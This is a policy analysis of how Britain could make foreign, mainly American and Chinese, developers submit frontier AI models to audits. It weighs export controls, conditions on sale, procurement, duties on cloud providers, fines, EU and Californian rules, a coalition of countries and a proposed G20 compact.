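Britain can also lose access to a model without passing any law. When the June 2026 export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable, which was on general sale, British customers who had built products on it lost access until the controls ended. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

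Export controls can prevent testing as well as sales. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the technology never leaves the United States. If the Commerce Department controlled an unreleased model this way, Anthropic would need the department's permission to let a British AISI researcher test it, even on a computer in San Francisco. Officials can also get a similar result by asking. The White House reportedly asked for American testers to see new models before AISI.

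A British duty to submit every new model would therefore sometimes require developers to do what American law forbids. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would cause far fewer conflicts. If an American order barred all foreigners from using a model, the developer could not sell it in Britain anyway, so the duty would not apply. A conflict would arise only if the American government allowed British sales but objected to AISI testing the model first. The developer would then have to postpone the British launch or persuade American officials to allow the test.

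American officials could also retaliate against Britain. President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government, worried about overregulation, has opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI. It may be no more tolerant of regulation by a foreign government. But the federal government's interest in testing grew during 2026, so it is harder for American officials to argue that testing is unreasonable in principle.

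### Conditions on sale

Dame Chi Onwurah has proposed barring the sale of untested models in Britain, which would be one way for Parliament to set the terms of sale, as Byrne wants. British officials would not need to enter an office in California to enforce this condition. The regulator would tell the developer what evidence it needs, and the developer could either provide it or give up its British customers. The MHRA already inspects some foreign medicine factories on much the same basis.

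If an American developer sells access to a model on its own servers, a British regulator could identify the seller and order it to block British customers. The developer would know where most of its customers are because it bills them. Italy's data protection authority issued a similar order in March 2023, when it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks, among other changes. Some Italians got round the block by disguising their location, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to run its services that way.

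A downloadable Chinese model is much harder to control. In January 2025 the same Italian authority acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had told it European law did not apply. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the company's models and run them. A British ban on sales might not cover such models, because developers often give them away. Parliament would have to regulate making a model available, even for free.

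The timing is also difficult. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. It published the weights 11 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). AISI could have used those 11 days to test the hosted version and warn British organisations, but a British regulator could not have stopped the download. DeepSeek's release of R1 and six smaller versions in January 2025 also put capable models beyond any American company's control.

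Parliament could instead put a duty on the websites that distribute open-weight models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that these models are distributed through GitHub and Hugging Face, which it describes as American-anchored infrastructure. Both companies could probably block British visitors from downloading a particular model. But Chinese sites also distribute Chinese models, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. A block would mostly stop law-abiding users, including security researchers who want to test what the model can do.

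### Procurement, deployers and cloud providers

The government could begin with its own contracts. It already requires Cyber Essentials certificates for some of them, and it could require an audit of any frontier model used to handle benefit claims or patients' records. This would need little or no new legislation. An American developer that wanted a contract would have to supply the audit evidence. A British company offering a service built on a Chinese open-weight model would have to commission the audit itself.

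Auditing a foreign developer's open-weight model would be easier in one respect than auditing a closed one, because anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access without the developer's permission. However, the auditor could not interview the developer's staff or find out what they had left out of the test results, and a criminal could already be using the same weights.

Conditions in public contracts would not affect most private use, so Parliament might also require banks, power companies and other important deployers to use only audited models. The October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might reach some developers in this way. British regulators already have power over these deployers, so they could enforce such a rule wherever the model came from. But the rule would put the burden on the organisations that know least about the model. A water company cannot make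 Moonshot explain how it trained Kimi K3, and the company's only safe choice might be to use a different model.

Cloud providers are a better target for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at only half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most British organisations would therefore have to rent computers to run it, and Parliament could require cloud providers to check for an audit before offering the model as a ready-made service. Checking would be harder when customers rent bare computers and install the model themselves, because providers do not normally inspect what their customers run. Cloud checks would also miss small models on private machines and criminals who rent computers abroad.

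### Fines and orders against foreign companies

Parliament can apply a law to a company in another country, but a British regulator may struggle to make that company pay a fine. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million. The Commissioner and Clearview were still disputing in October 2025 whether British data protection law covered the company. The same month, Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. American courts do not usually enforce another country's fines.

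Britain would have leverage over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they have staff, contracts and income there that they would not want to lose. A regulator could also have a power like Ofcom's to ask a court to order payment companies to stop serving an offender. Neither would affect a Chinese developer that earns nothing in Britain and publishes its models for free.

| Lever | Hosted American model | Downloadable Chinese model |
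|---|---|---|
| Condition on sale | Strong: the developer bills British customers and can block them | Weak: copies remain available after a ban |
| Public procurement | Strong for government contracts | Strong for government contracts, but the supplier must commission the audit |
| Duty on deployers | Strong for regulated firms | Strong for regulated firms, which may be unable to get the developer's records |
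| Duty on cloud providers | Useful when customers buy access through a cloud company | Useful for very large models, weak for small ones |
| Fines on the developer | Strong if it has income or property in Britain | Weak if it has neither |

Britain's leverage is therefore strongest over the companies that already cooperate most with AISI. This could be unfair to them, and it could encourage British firms to switch from a tested American model to an untested Chinese one. Deployers and cloud providers should have to apply the same standard to both. Even then, a British law could more easily stop hospitals from using an unaudited open-weight model than stop criminals from using it.

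### Would developers leave Britain?

Suppose an American developer earns £2 billion a year in Britain, and an audit costs £1 million and delays the release of a new model by four weeks. The fee would be trivial, but the developer normally earns about £150 million in four weeks. Most of that income would be safe because customers would keep paying for the older model, but the developer would still care far more about the regulator's deadline than about the auditor's fee.

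A developer could also withhold a model from Britain to discourage other countries from demanding reviews. If it accepted a four-week British review, 20 governments might each ask for one. This is the strongest reason to take Reynolds's fear seriously, even though leaving would cost the developer more than complying. Parliament could reduce the risk by setting a short deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless the regulator had found a specific danger. Parliament could also let approved security teams use the model during the review, so that British defenders were not the last to get it.

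### European and Californian requirements

American developers already face laws on outside assessment. The EU's AI Act can apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer AI in the EU, as *EADC* (2026) notes. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require an outside audit before every release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

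The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and most of its commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August*. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. For open-weight models, the code emphasises safeguards before release because developers can do little to monitor misuse afterwards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains.

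California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual audits. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues.

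In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than California requires. The accord they signed with the White House in September contained no deadlines, but they have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company will form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

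| Arrangement | Outside assessment | If a developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer may test its own model, but the Commission can commission independent experts | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
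| California's SB 53 | None required, but the developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators | Penalties of up to $1 million for each violation |
| White House accord | An external auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | No legal penalty, because the pledge is voluntary |

Europe's experience so far suggests that American companies will comply with a foreign law, though not always fully. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab checked the training data summaries that the EU AI Act requires developers to publish. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that Anthropic had published separate summaries for related models. But most developers that used Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, did not say which version they had used, so readers could not tell which pages a model had learned from. A British law would need to specify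 what an audit report must contain, or developers could comply without revealing much.

### Accepting other countries' audits

These arrangements make it harder to argue that a British audit would impose an entirely new burden. They might also let Britain use other countries' audits instead of repeating them, as the MHRA does with foreign drug approvals, which would save scarce staff. Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli put AISI's annual funding at £80 million, compared with more than £2 trillion of worldwide spending on AI. The latest Budget added £500 million, but the government has to divide it between testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

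The British regulator would need the evidence behind a foreign audit's conclusions, including a list of anything the developer had refused to show. It would also need to know who chose the auditor, because each developer hires its own under the White House accord. If the audit report did not cover a danger that worried Britain, such as attacks on hospital systems, AISI could test for just that danger.

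The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) suggests a similar division of work between AISI and the EU's AI Office. The two bodies would agree on consistent measures, divide responsibility for evaluations, and meet to interpret the results. They would share information about incidents but work separately where confidentiality or different priorities required it. Britain could add a deadline of perhaps ten working days for accepting a foreign report or asking for specific further tests.

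Accepting American audits would, however, leave Britain dependent on American companies and officials. The companies could abandon their voluntary pledges, or officials could classify the most important part of a report. British law should therefore let the regulator commission its own audit when a foreign one is late, incomplete or secret. The regulator might have to do this routinely for Chinese models. China requires developers to assess public AI services, but those assessments focus heavily on what chatbots are allowed to output, so a British hospital would learn little from them about cyberattacks.

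### Byrne's coalition of countries

Because Britain has limited bargaining power, Byrne proposes a coalition of countries that would set terms together. Britain accounts for a little over 3 per cent of the world economy. Together with the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, it would account for about 30 per cent, more than the United States. Economic output is only a rough guide to what each country spends on AI, but a developer could give up the British market much more easily than all of these markets.

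A coalition would also help developers if its members accepted a single audit, because one review that opened 32 markets would be far less work than 32 separate reviews. No developer could then intimidate the other members by punishing one country. The committee has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

Each member of a coalition would have a reason to drop the audit requirement. If a developer offered Japan its new model a month early in return for skipping the audit, Japanese companies would gain an advantage over their competitors. A coalition would also take time to negotiate, and its members might agree only on a weak standard. Britain could start most quickly by aligning its requirements with the European code, which several leading American developers have already accepted. That might be awkward for ministers who have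 promised a lighter approach than the EU's.

### The Manchester Compact

The government wants a much broader agreement. In September 2026, Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global deal on AI, presenting the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The planned agreement, which he now calls the Manchester Compact, would cover his four principles, including independent checks on developers. He hopes G20 leaders will agree it at their summit in November 2027.

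*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to developers that want independent evaluations. In a parliamentary answer published on 27 November, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said full details of Britain's G20 priorities would come after the Miami summit.

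The G20 includes both the United States and China, but Byrne's coalition might not. An agreement that covered both countries could affect the developers Britain finds hardest to reach. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, Burnham replied that some people in the industry, worried by the pace of progress, had told the government that intervention was needed.

The G20 cannot make its members keep their promises, and it normally works by consensus. The United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. A G20 compact adopted without the United States would leave out the government with the most influence over OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain has also been reluctant, joining the United States at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 in refusing to sign a declaration that China and dozens of other countries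 supported.

Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, and the government has no timetable for such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

Parliament could pass a law while Britain negotiates a compact. The law could give a regulator power to require audits, and let ministers decide when to bring that power into force and which foreign audits to accept. Other governments would then know that Britain could act if the talks failed. But the power would protect nobody until it was used, so Parliament should set a date by which ministers must either use it or explain why they haven't.

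### Evidence that a mandate delays releases

Researchers could test Reynolds's prediction if someone records, before a British law takes effect, when each model becomes available in the United States, Britain and several similar countries without an audit law, such as Canada and Australia. They should record separate dates for the app and the version for software developers, since Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans in one form 71 days before the other.

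If a developer released a model in Canada and Australia on the same day as in the United States but in Britain six weeks later, the British law would be a likely cause of the delay. If the model was also late in Canada and Australia, American controls or a shortage of computing power would be more likely causes. The regulator should also publish how long each review took, because a developer might blame the law for a delay that continued long after the review had ended.

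Counting delays alone would take years to settle the question. The four companies in GovAI's study averaged about 47 releases a year, so a 7 per cent rate means about three British delays annually. If an audit law doubled that rate, researchers would see seven or more delays in only about half of all years, and they would see that many in one year in 20 even if the law had no effect. The length of each delay, and whether it affected a leading model, would provide better evidence sooner.

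The EU offers an earlier test of Reynolds's warning, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and Britain still has no equivalent law. If developers start releasing their leading models in Britain weeks earlier than in the EU, and data protection does not explain the gap, Reynolds will have much better evidence than he has now. His warning will be less convincing if they keep releasing them in both places on the same day, although the EU's much larger market may give it bargaining power that Britain lacks.
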